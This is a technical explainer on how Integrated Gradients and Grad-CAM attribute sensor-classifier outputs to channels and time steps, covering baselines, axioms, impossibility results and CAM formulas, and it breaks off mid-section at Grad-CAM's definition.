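# Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on multichannel sensor data: how they work and where they fail

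## Sensor recordings, classifiers and attribution maps

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM estimate which parts of an input contributed to a neural network's output. Researchers developed both mainly for networks that classify photographs, where the result is a heat map over the picture. Engineers and clinicians now also apply them to recordings from sensors, such as accelerometers on the wrist, electrodes on the chest or scalp, and vibration sensors on machines. The network takes in several signals at once and returns a label, such as "walking upstairs" or "atrial fibrillation". An accurate heat map marks the moments and sensors that contributed to that label. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients of the output along a path from a reference input to the real one. Grad-CAM weights the activations in the network's last convolutional layer by their importance for a class. The main difficulty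 is detecting when a map misrepresents how the network reached its label, which can happen even when the label is correct.

### One window of data

*Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a public dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, makes a good running example. Thirty volunteers wore a phone at the waist while they walked, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. Fifty times a second, the phone's accelerometer measured acceleration along three axes and its gyroscope measured the speed of rotation around three axes. The dataset contains these recordings as 2.56-second pieces of 128 readings, each overlapping the next by half.

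Such a piece is called a window. It is a table with T rows, one per time step, and D columns, one per channel. A channel is one quantity measured over time, such as acceleration along the x-axis. Here T is 128 and D is 6, so the window holds 768 numbers, and $x_{t,d}$ is the number in row t and column d.

The rows are 20 milliseconds apart, so the table cannot properly represent any vibration faster than 25 cycles a second. Sampling rates and window lengths vary between projects. *Inertia-1* (Xu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 18.2 million hours of motion recordings to train general-purpose models, and compared windows from ten seconds to two hours long and sampling rates from 20 readings a second down to one every five seconds. A two-hour window at 20 readings a second would have 144,000 rows, far too many for anyone to inspect its map cell by cell.

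The channels overlap in what they record. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* that an accelerometer registers gravity and movement together, so a single channel carries both posture and motion. The UCI dataset has nine channels because its makers filtered out gravity and supplied the remaining "body acceleration" alongside the total. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, measured how much the sensors duplicate each other on these data. A network with only the acceleration channels scored 0.930 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every activity equally and has a maximum of 1. Adding the gyroscope raised the score to 0.935, well within the variation between test folds, while the gyroscope alone gave 0.846.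 A network with all nine channels could therefore use the gyroscope a good deal or almost ignore it and score about the same, which makes an attribution map useful but also hard to check.

Acceleration and rotation come in different units, so most pipelines standardise each channel before training. Pebrianto's pipeline does this in the usual way, subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $z_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - \mu_d)/\sigma_d$, with both computed from the training data only. Afterwards, a zero in the table represents the channel's training average, not silence or a missing sensor. This matters because several methods treat zero as the absence of a signal.

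Sensor recordings also contain noise. Drift is a slow departure from the true value. *IMU- and Vision-Based Measurement Techniques for Joint Kinematics* describes how small biases in inertial sensors build up into growing errors when software integrates the signal over time, for instance to calculate angle from rotation speed. Motion artefacts arise when movement disturbs the measurement. In an example from *Motion Artifacts in Dynamic EEG Recordings*, a person walks while scalp electrodes record brain activity, and the voltage of one channel swings slowly in time with the steps while most other channels stay clean. *High-Reliability Signal Quality Validation for Biosignals Using Sensor Fusion and Software Indices* (Adams, 2026) lists the effects of loose electrodes as sudden baseline jumps, noise and complete loss of signal.

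Filters remove some of this, but they work poorly where the disturbance occupies the same frequencies as the signal. *A Systematic Review of Techniques for Artifact Detection and Artifact Category Identification* reports that this overlap is typical of movement in wearable brain recordings. In electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), a shifting electrode causes the most trouble. According to PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, the resulting artefact can look like an ectopic beat, an extra heartbeat that starts in the wrong place. Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba (2026) point out in *From Biosignals to Bedside* that the position and alignment of worn motion sensors differ between people and between days, and that these differences affect activity classifiers.

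Noise of this kind often correlates with the label. For example, a network trained to tell walking from standing by brain signals may instead detect the swing of a loose electrode.

### How a network processes the window

A classifier computes a score for each class, $S_c(x)$, from the table and predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers for sensor data belong to three families of neural network.

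A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis. A filter of length k is a block of k by D weights. At each position the network multiplies the block with the k rows beneath it, adds everything up and applies a simple non-linear function g:

$$a_t = g\Big(b + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{i,d}\,x_{t+i,d}\Big)$$

The output is large where the signal resembles the filter's pattern. The sum runs over both channels and time, so $a_t$ has a position in time but no longer belongs to any one channel. Later layers filter these outputs again, so they cover longer stretches of the signal. For example, three layers with filters of length 5 cover 13 readings, about a quarter of a second at 50 readings a second. Pebrianto's network of this type has three convolutional blocks, averages their output over time and passes the averages to a final weighted sum.

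A recurrent network processes the table row by row, updating a list of numbers called its state. In the most common kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step and how much the new row changes it. Many LSTMs for activity recognition are bidirectional, meaning they process the window forwards and backwards and combine the results. In the forward direction, an early reading can affect the score only through all the updates that follow it.

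Transformers connect distant moments directly through attention. Each position receives a weighted average of information from all positions, and the network computes the weights afresh for every window. The positions are often short patches instead of single readings. Mohd Noor and Baraka (2026), in *Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture for Sensor-based Activity Recognition*, divide a window of L readings into L/P patches of P readings each, convert every patch into a vector that mixes its channels, and add a code for its place in the sequence. They also built a convolutional version, and say that it suits local patterns while the transformer captures long-range ones. *Efficient and Adaptive Human Activity Recognition via LLM Backbones* (2026) similarly lists the limited reach of convolutions and the step-by-step processing of LSTMs as handicaps.

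The handicaps may not show up in accuracy. Pebrianto's four networks, one convolutional, one recurrent and two mixed, had accuracies between 0.932 and 0.936 on the UCI data, so we can't tell from these scores whether they rely on the same evidence.

All three families are differentiable, meaning that a small change in a reading changes the score at a definite rate, called the gradient, $\partial S_c/\partial x_{t,d}$. If raising the x-axis reading in row 40 by 0.01 raises the score for "upstairs" by 0.03 while every other reading stays the same, the gradient there is about 3. A single backward pass through the network computes all 768 gradients using the chain rule, which training also uses to adjust the weights.

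A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change around the present value, not the effect of removing the reading altogether. It also depends on units. Dividing the gradient with respect to a standardised reading by $\sigma_d$ gives the gradient with respect to the raw reading, so converting to raw units can change which channel appears to matter most.

### Attribution maps and the methods that make them

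An attribution map gives a score to each part of the window for one chosen output. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) uses the most detailed form, in which every cell of the table gets its own score $r_{t,d}$. A positive score counts towards the class and a negative one against it. Other maps give each time step a single score and don't score channels separately.

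Users read such a map to learn when the decisive event happened and which channel carried it. A full table, with a row for each time step and a column for each channel, can address both questions. Adding the scores across each row gives a curve over time, and adding down each column ranks the channels. However, scores with opposite signs cancel in these sums. If the x-axis has a score of +2 at some moment and the y-axis −2, the row's total is zero, as if nothing had happened. Using absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the direction. A map with scores only for time steps cannot show which channel mattered.

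Studies of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM usually test them beside several other methods:

- Plain gradient, also called saliency, takes the gradient itself as the score, often without its sign.
- Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the reading it belongs to, so a reading of zero always scores zero.
- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input and passes the difference in output back, layer by layer, to the readings.
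- Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer according to what they contributed.
- Occlusion, or feature ablation, replaces one reading or block of readings with a neutral value and records how far the score moves.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages a reading's effect over many combinations of the other readings.
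- LIME makes altered copies of the window and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's outputs on them, giving the copies nearest the original the most weight.

On sensor data, LIME generally alters whole segments or computed features. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such applications and reports that LIME's results can vary from one window to the next when channels are strongly correlated, as sensor channels tend to be.

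### Faithful, plausible, stable

People may call an attribution map good because it is faithful, plausible or stable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the first two properties for language models, and the distinction applies unchanged to sensor data. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. A map is stable if it changes little when the input is slightly disturbed or the model is retrained.

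Suppose a network is trained to distinguish climbing stairs from walking on flat ground, using recordings in which the phone was tilted whenever people climbed. A tilt of ten degrees puts about 0.17 g of gravity on an x-axis that was previously level. The network can then tell the two activities apart from the average x-axis reading and ignore the steps. A map with even scores along the whole x-axis would be faithful, though a gait expert would find it implausible. A map with a peak at every footfall would look convincing but be wrong, because the network doesn't use the footfalls. A map that highlighted the middle second of the window for every recording would be perfectly stable but neither faithful nor plausible.

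The tilted phone is a hypothetical example, but networks do seem to use such incidental cues. On a second dataset, KU-HAR, one of Pebrianto's networks scored 0.894 when windows from the same people were in both the training and test data, and 0.801 when the test people were new. Part of the higher score presumably came from traits of particular people or how they wore the phone.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a convincing but wrong map can lead users to believe in a rationale the model does not have. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out expert labels of the "right" evidence, because these record what the model ought to use, which may differ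 from what it does use. On this view, a cardiologist's agreement with a map of an ECG is evidence that the map is plausible. It is evidence about the network only if we assume that the network works as cardiologists do.

If two nearly identical windows get nearly identical outputs but very different maps, at least one of the maps is suspect. Passing this stability check proves little about faithfulness, as the map of the middle second shows. It is less clear what to conclude when maps change after retraining. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without defending, an assumption behind much of the literature that two models with the same predictions must reason alike. If so, different maps for the two models would count against the attribution method. The assumption looks weak when sensor channels duplicate each other, because one training run may produce a model that relies on the accelerometer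 and the next a model that relies on the gyroscope. Faithful maps of these two models should differ.

### Why errors are harder to see in a signal

An ordinary viewer can sometimes tell from a photograph's attribution map that something is wrong. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) note in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* that everyone understands a map that highlights a rooster's comb, whereas a time series is often unintelligible without expert knowledge. Highlighting the comb only makes the map plausible, since the network might be using something else. But if the map highlights the fence behind the bird, the viewer knows that either the network or the map has gone wrong. The same viewer could not tell whether a peak at row 71 of the gyroscope's y-axis was a similar mistake.

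Expert knowledge closes only part of this gap. Kundu and colleagues note that sensor signals are noisy, correlated and only indirectly related to the activities they are used to identify. Sometimes the noise resembles the evidence. If a network mistakes the bump caused by a shifting electrode for an ectopic beat, a faithful map highlights that bump, and a doctor may well find the highlight reasonable.

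The property that determines the classification may also have no specific location in the recording. Kuschel and colleagues object that attribution maps show where the important region is, which assumes that the information is in a few places. A network that responds to the rhythm of someone's steps uses the whole window, because no single reading contains the rhythm. Even correct scores can be too numerous to take in, which *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) identifies as a problem whenever many time steps and channels contribute at once.

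For these reasons, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) called for objective measurement instead of blind trust in *Don't Get Me Wrong*. They compared nine methods on six measures of quality, and no method was consistently best. The measures are indirect because nobody can observe a network's reasoning and compare a map with it. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes for language models. For sensor data, the available evidence comes from synthetic series with known answers, networks with randomised weights or labels, deletion tests on real recordings, repeated measurement and retraining, and comparison with expert knowledge.

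## How Integrated Gradients scores each channel and time step

Integrated Gradients, or IG, corrects a particular weakness of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated the weakness with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, an effect called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map gives the input no credit, even though reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

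A network that classifies sensor data can saturate in the same way. Suppose the score for "running" rises with vertical acceleration up to 20 m/s² and then levels off. If the peaks in a window reach 30 m/s², a small change to any one of them doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero at the readings that make the window look like running.

IG also measures the gradient at weaker versions of the input, where the output is still changing. In the example, the gradient is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

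### The path from the baseline to the window

The method needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "no signal". For sensor data this is another table with T rows and D columns. IG moves from the baseline to the real window in a straight line and changes all the readings in step, so that at a fraction α of the way the table is x′ + α(x − x′). The score of the reading at time step t in channel d, for class c, is

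$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient for that reading along the path, and the factor in front is the distance between the reading and its baseline value. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) \approx (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d})\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

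Each point takes one backward pass, so 200 points take 200 passes however many channels there are.

For example, suppose a model outputs a·g, where a is an accelerometer reading and g is a gyroscope reading. With a = 2 and g = 3, the output is 6. If the baseline is zero for both, the readings along the path are 2α and 3α. The gradient with respect to a is g, which averages 1.5 along the path. Multiplying that by a's distance of 2 from the baseline gives the accelerometer a score of 3. The gradient with respect to g is a, which averages 1, and multiplying that by g's distance of 3 also gives the gyroscope a score of 3.

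With 20 points, the sum above gives 3.15 for each reading, an error of 5%. With 300 points it gives 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually keep the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network.

### What the axioms guarantee

The two scores add up to 6, the difference between the output for the window and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness:

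$$\sum_{t,d} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α grows, the class score changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the gradients, each multiplied by its reading's difference from the baseline. Adding up that rate over the whole path gives the total change in the score. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the two sides of the equation after every calculation, because a gap means that m was too small. The comparison checks only the arithmetic, since completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the readings.

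Sensitivity makes two requirements. First, if the window and the baseline differ in only one reading and produce different outputs, that reading must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement when the network saturates. IG meets it because, by completeness, the one reading that differs gets a score equal to the whole change in output. Second, any reading that never affects the output must get a score of zero.

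Implementation invariance means that two networks with equal outputs for every possible input must get identical maps, even if they are built differently. IG satisfies this axiom because a gradient depends only on the function the network computes. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP also satisfies it, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. Those two pass finite differences from layer to layer instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences.

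IG scores also do not depend on a channel's units, unlike plain gradients. Converting a channel from g to m/s² multiplies the distance from the baseline by 9.81 and divides the gradient by 9.81, so the score stays the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance, which means that stretching or shifting the input and the baseline does not change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match.

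These axioms still allow many ways of dividing the total, because every path from the baseline to the window satisfies completeness. In the a·g model, a path could raise the accelerometer to 2 while the gyroscope stays at zero, then raise the gyroscope. The accelerometer would score 0 and the gyroscope 6. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes a function's output, and the inputs have equal values in both the window and the baseline, they should get equal scores. They argue that the straight line is the only single path that always gives such inputs equal scores.

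Averages over several paths can achieve it too. The Shapley value is one such average, and its scores can differ from those of IG. For the smaller of two readings, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, IG gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller reading all along the path. The Shapley value gives each reading one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

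Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experimental test they could think of mixed up errors caused by unnatural test inputs, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method. Axioms rule out some faults in advance, but they are a weak basis for comparing methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If two methods satisfy the same axioms and agree, some of that agreement comes from the axioms and is weak evidence about the network. Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that IG does not address interactions between inputs, and the output of the a·g model depends entirely on such an interaction.

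### Baselines for sensor data

An accelerometer at rest registers gravity, so zero is an odd choice for "no signal". A reading of zero on all axes means that the phone is in free fall. Suppose the baseline in the a·g model is instead (1, 0), where 1 is the accelerometer reading at rest, in units of gravity, and 0 means no rotation. The readings along the path are then 1 + α and 3α. The accelerometer's gradient still averages 1.5, but its distance from the baseline is now only 1, so its score falls to 1.5. The gyroscope's gradient averages 1.5 and its distance is 3, so its score rises to 4.5.

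Both pairs of scores sum to 6, and the model's output is zero at both baselines. We therefore can't use completeness to choose between them, or Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero. The scores differ even more with baselines further from zero. An accelerometer baseline of 2 gives scores of 0 and 6, and a baseline of −2 gives 6 and 0. The right baseline depends on the comparison we want to make. If we want to know how the window differs from a phone lying still, (1, 0) is the better baseline.

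The same discrepancy can arise without anyone deliberately changing the baseline. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every input of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They then adjusted the biases b in the first layer to cancel it:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m$$

Here w stands for the first-layer weights. The original and adjusted networks return the same output for each image and have the same gradients. But with an all-zero baseline, IG produced different maps for them because the distance x − x′ had changed by m. Using the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline removed the difference, since that value shifts along with the images. This baseline failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the map.

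In the a·g model, suppose an engineer subtracts gravity from the accelerometer reading and rewrites the model as (a′ + 1)·g, with a′ = a − 1. The output is still 6, but a baseline of zero now corresponds to an accelerometer reading of 1 on the old scale. The accelerometer's score therefore falls from 3 to 1.5, and the score for g rises from 3 to 4.5. The same discrepancy can arise with datasets that supply both total acceleration and acceleration without gravity, such as the UCI phone recordings. Defining the baseline as a physical state and converting it together with the data avoids this.

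Standardising each channel removes a constant offset, because the offset shifts the channel's mean too. It also makes a baseline of zero equal to the training average, so any reading at that average scores exactly zero, whatever its gradient. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows this effect on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion that circles around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables seemed to matter little near the centre. A network may well rely on a channel being at its average, for instance to tell a normal posture from an unusual one, and the scores from this baseline would not show that.

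The average may also be a state that never occurs, which the same paper notes is common when there are many variables. Suppose people spend equal time on six activities, five of them upright and one lying down. The phone's vertical axis measures 1 unit of gravity in the upright activities, and another axis measures 1 when the person lies down. The averages are about 0.83 and 0.17, which give a combined magnitude (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 0.85. A phone at rest always measures a magnitude of 1, so it can't produce these readings.

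A baseline without movement causes a further problem for still activities. The classifier could easily label a flat signal "standing". Its output for the baseline would then be close to its output for a real window of standing, and the scores, which sum to the difference, would add up to almost zero. The map could be nearly blank, or contain large positive and negative scores that cancel.

For ECGs, *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) uses a recording of the person sitting as the baseline instead of zeros, because no living heart produces a flat line at zero and cardiologists compare a recording with a normal or resting ECG. The network recognised which of seven activities a person was doing with 98.5% accuracy, using ECGs from 54 people. If the resting heartbeats don't line up with those in the window,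 the difference between the two recordings produces spurious scores, so the researchers shifted the resting ECG by up to one heartbeat and kept the position with the largest inner product, a measure of how well two signals match.

Their maps gave low scores to the QRS complex, the tall spike of each heartbeat, and high scores to the smaller P and T waves before and after it. The researchers consider this plausible because exercise changes the spike least. But the baseline probably also helps lower the spike's scores. Tall spikes dominate the inner product, so the best shift tends to line up the spikes in the input and the baseline, which makes x − x′ small there even if the network relies on the spike. Shifting also cannot correct for differences in heart rate, so if the heart beats faster during a run, the later beats drift out of line with the resting ones.

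*Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (Franz, Duthé and colleagues, 2026) compares three baselines on the same networks. The researchers mounted a wing section on a beam in a wind tunnel, sawed into the beam in stages and recorded the pressure at 37 sensors. Their convolutional networks, one for each of two wing angles, sorted windows of 150 time steps into six structural states. They also checked how often the networks gave the correct label when the baselines were used as inputs.

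| Baseline | What it preserves | Usual range of a channel's total score | Accuracy on the baseline alone (wing at 0° / 8°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Nothing | −2 to 2 | 16.7% / 16.7% |
| Each channel without its offset | Changes over time | −2 to 2 | 16.7% / 16.7% |
| Each channel's mean | Differences between sensors | −0.5 to 0.5 | 50.4% / 62.0% |

With all three baselines, Integrated Gradients highlighted sensors near the front edge of the wing. In one example window, the zero baseline and the baseline without offsets concentrated the scores on three neighbouring sensors, in bursts lasting several time steps. Using the channel means as the baseline gave weaker scores, scattered over single time steps and more sensors. Franz and colleagues attribute the scatter to the baseline, since the vibrations of interest last much longer than one reading. The formula supports this explanation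 because, with this baseline, x − x′ consists only of fluctuations around the mean, including noise.

The scores were weaker because the networks could often recognise the damage from the channel means alone, which left less difference in output to distribute. A new network that received only the 37 means reached 86.5% and 83.7% accuracy at the two angles, while one trained on the signals without offsets reached 47.4% and 34.8%. Anyone who saw only the map based on channel means might have concluded that no sensor mattered much. Running the model on the baseline, which takes a single pass, guards against this mistake.

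Rankings of whole channels may be less fragile. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained networks to detect depression from 19-channel EEGs (recordings of electrical activity from the scalp) of 140 people. IG ranked the channels in much the same order with a zero baseline as with an alternative. But they describe the alternative inconsistently, as random noise with the statistics of the training data in the methods section and as a baseline specific to each person in the results section. They also averaged absolute scores over time, people and five networks before ranking the channels, which can hide large changes in individual maps. They found the scores over time comparatively unstable.

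In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose a general rule that the baseline should be a realistic input on the decision boundary, where the network has no preference between two classes. Of the points that qualify, they take the one nearest to the input, so that the path does not cross the boundary several times. They tested the rule only on synthetic data with two classes, none of it time series. With this baseline, the scores explain what moved the network from undecided to its label, which may differ from what separates walking from rest.

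### Signals the model has never met

Even with a sensible baseline, most of the path may consist of inputs unlike the training data. With a baseline of zero, the intermediate inputs are αx, the whole window scaled down by α. At α = 0.1, a recording of brisk walking keeps its rhythm and shape but has a tenth of its amplitude, a combination that real walking doesn't produce. The network wasn't trained on such signals, so its gradients there depend on how it extrapolates. IG gives these gradients the same weight as those near the real window.

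In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) raise a second objection to shrinking the whole window. All the readings keep their proportions, so IG never tests how the network responds when a pattern in time is broken up. If a network recognises a step by a peak followed by a dip, IG only evaluates the network on windows where the peak and dip have shrunk together. Their version of IG keeps random segments of the window at their real values while the rest shrinks.

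Even with a realistic baseline, the path can pass through unrealistic signals. The midpoint between a resting ECG and an exercise ECG whose heartbeats don't line up contains the beats from both recordings, each at half its height. Aligning the recordings, as Getnet and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) demonstrates the consequence with two models that agree on all data that can occur but differ on other inputs. One variable had no influence on the output for data that can occur, so its score should have been 0 for both models. IG gave it 0 for one model and 0.20 for the other. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because it applies only to models that agree on every possible input. IG may describe the function correctly here, but someone studying a sensor network usually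 wants to know how the model responds to signals that sensors actually produce.

### Compensated Integrated Gradients

In *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the need to choose a baseline. They wanted one score for each EEG electrode and used Shapley sampling as their standard. Shapley sampling estimates the Shapley value by adding channels in many random orders and recording how the output changes. It doesn't require a single baseline, but it takes many passes through the network.

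Their shortcut is to run Shapley sampling on one example window x*, compare the result with IG, and add the difference to the IG scores of all other windows:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_d(x) = \mathrm{IG}_d(x) + \big[\mathrm{SS}_d(x^*) - \mathrm{IG}_d(x^*)\big]$$

The correction is valid if it is the same for every window. This holds when the network processes each channel separately and adds the results, so the output is a sum of functions $h_d(x_d)$, where $x_d$ is the whole recording of channel d. IG then gives channel d a score of $h_d(x_d) - h_d(x'_d)$, and Shapley sampling gives it $h_d(x_d)$ minus the average of $h_d$ over the reference recordings. Only $h_d(x_d)$ depends on the window, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

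When the model combines channels, the cancellation fails. In the a·g model, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) lowers the accelerometer's score by g/2. The drop is 1.5 when the gyroscope reads 3 and 1 when it reads 2, so no single constant can correct the score in both windows.

Kawai and colleagues tested the method on recordings of sleep stages, epileptic seizures and alcoholism. For networks that kept the channels separate, the compensated scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with Shapley sampling scores for every class, while ordinary IG with a zero baseline had correlations of 0.18 to 0.93. For networks that mixed the channels, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.92 for the compensated scores and −0.04 to 0.70 for ordinary IG.

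These figures measure agreement with Shapley sampling, which stood in for the true contributions because those were unknown. Some of the agreement is built in, since the correction also comes from Shapley sampling. The results show that a method can reproduce Shapley sampling with less computation, which is useful only if Shapley sampling is faithful. Shapley sampling usually fills in missing channels with values from other recordings, so the choice of those recordings replaces the choice of baseline.

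For 200 windows from 61 electrodes, the compensated version took 650,000 passes, compared with 12.2 million for full Shapley sampling and 40,000 for ordinary IG. Most of the 650,000 were for Shapley sampling on ten example windows, used instead of one to reduce random error. Keeping the channels separate also lowered accuracy, from 77.1% to 69.5% on the alcoholism data and from 88.7% to 83.4% on the seizure data. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for a better map, especially in EEG, where relations between electrodes carry information.

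### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit that applies to IG with almost any baseline. The limit concerns questions about the model's behaviour near the present input, such as whether the score for "upstairs" would rise if this reading were a little higher, or whether the score responds to this reading at all.

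The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP both qualify. There are two further assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

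A user may want to tell any two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. In the worst case over all possible models, the chance of recognising one behaviour plus the chance of recognising the other is at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. For example, suppose the input is a single reading of 2 and the baseline is 0. One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the reading, so its slope at the reading is +0.5. Another model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1, so its slope at the reading is −0.5. Completeness gives the reading a score of 1 in both models, so a positive score doesn't imply that a higher reading would raise the output. If the second model's output fell to 0 instead of 1, the reading's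 score would be 0 even though the model responds strongly to it.

Models like these could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the tests, both at predicting the direction of a change and at finding inputs that affect the output. IG generally did worse with a baseline of zero (the mean in the standardised tables) than with the minimum of each input. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets contained sensor recordings, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to sensor data.

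The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly. It also does not rule out using IG to divide up the difference in the model's output between a window and a stated baseline, although the division is partly a convention when channels interact. The plain gradient directly measures how the output responds to very small changes in the window, while IG can still fail at this because its scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the window. A separate theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), with a computer-checked proof, limits rankings of inputs that largely duplicate each other.

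Users can also get around the limit by running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will reveal whether an input affects the output, provided that the output cannot change arbitrarily fast. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together, so nobody could search a window of 768 readings this way. Changing one channel or one short stretch at a time is practical, and users can choose where to start from an IG map.

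## How CAM and Grad-CAM score time steps, and what happens to the channels

Class activation mapping (CAM) and its generalisation, Grad-CAM, score positions in the output of the network's last convolutional layer instead of cells of the window. They need no baseline and very little computation. But the resulting map of scores is often coarser than the window, and in most networks for sensor data it has no channel dimension.

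### From photographs to time series

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for image classifiers that use global average pooling. In these networks, each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations. Global average pooling reduces each grid to its average, and the network computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Applying the class weights before averaging gives the same score, so CAM adds the weighted grids together to show how much each location contributed. Enlarging the resulting grid to the size of the image gives the heat map.

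Many image classifiers of the time instead had fully connected layers before the output. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and retrained the networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, applied CAM to time series. Their network has three convolutional layers with filters 8, 5 and 3 readings long, followed by global average pooling and a weighted sum. The filters move one reading at a time and no layer shortens the signal, so the map can be as long as the series. They trained the network on 44 public datasets and showed maps for two of them. In one dataset, the map highlighted a sharp drop in the signal for one class and a long plateau for another. These maps look sensible, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the network depended on the highlighted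 parts. Every series also had only one channel, so the question of which channel mattered did not arise.

### The formulas in one dimension

Let $A_{k,t}$ be the activation of filter k at position t in the last convolutional layer, which has N positions. With global average pooling, the score for class c is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_{k,t}$$

where $w_k^c$ is the output weight of filter k for that class and $b_c$ is a constant. The CAM map is

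$$\mathrm{CAM}_t^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{k,t}$$

The class score equals the average of the map over all positions plus the constant. Zhou et al. and Wang et al. define pooling as a sum instead of an average, which changes only the scale.

Other networks have no single output weight for each filter. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight with the average gradient of the class score with respect to the filter's activations:

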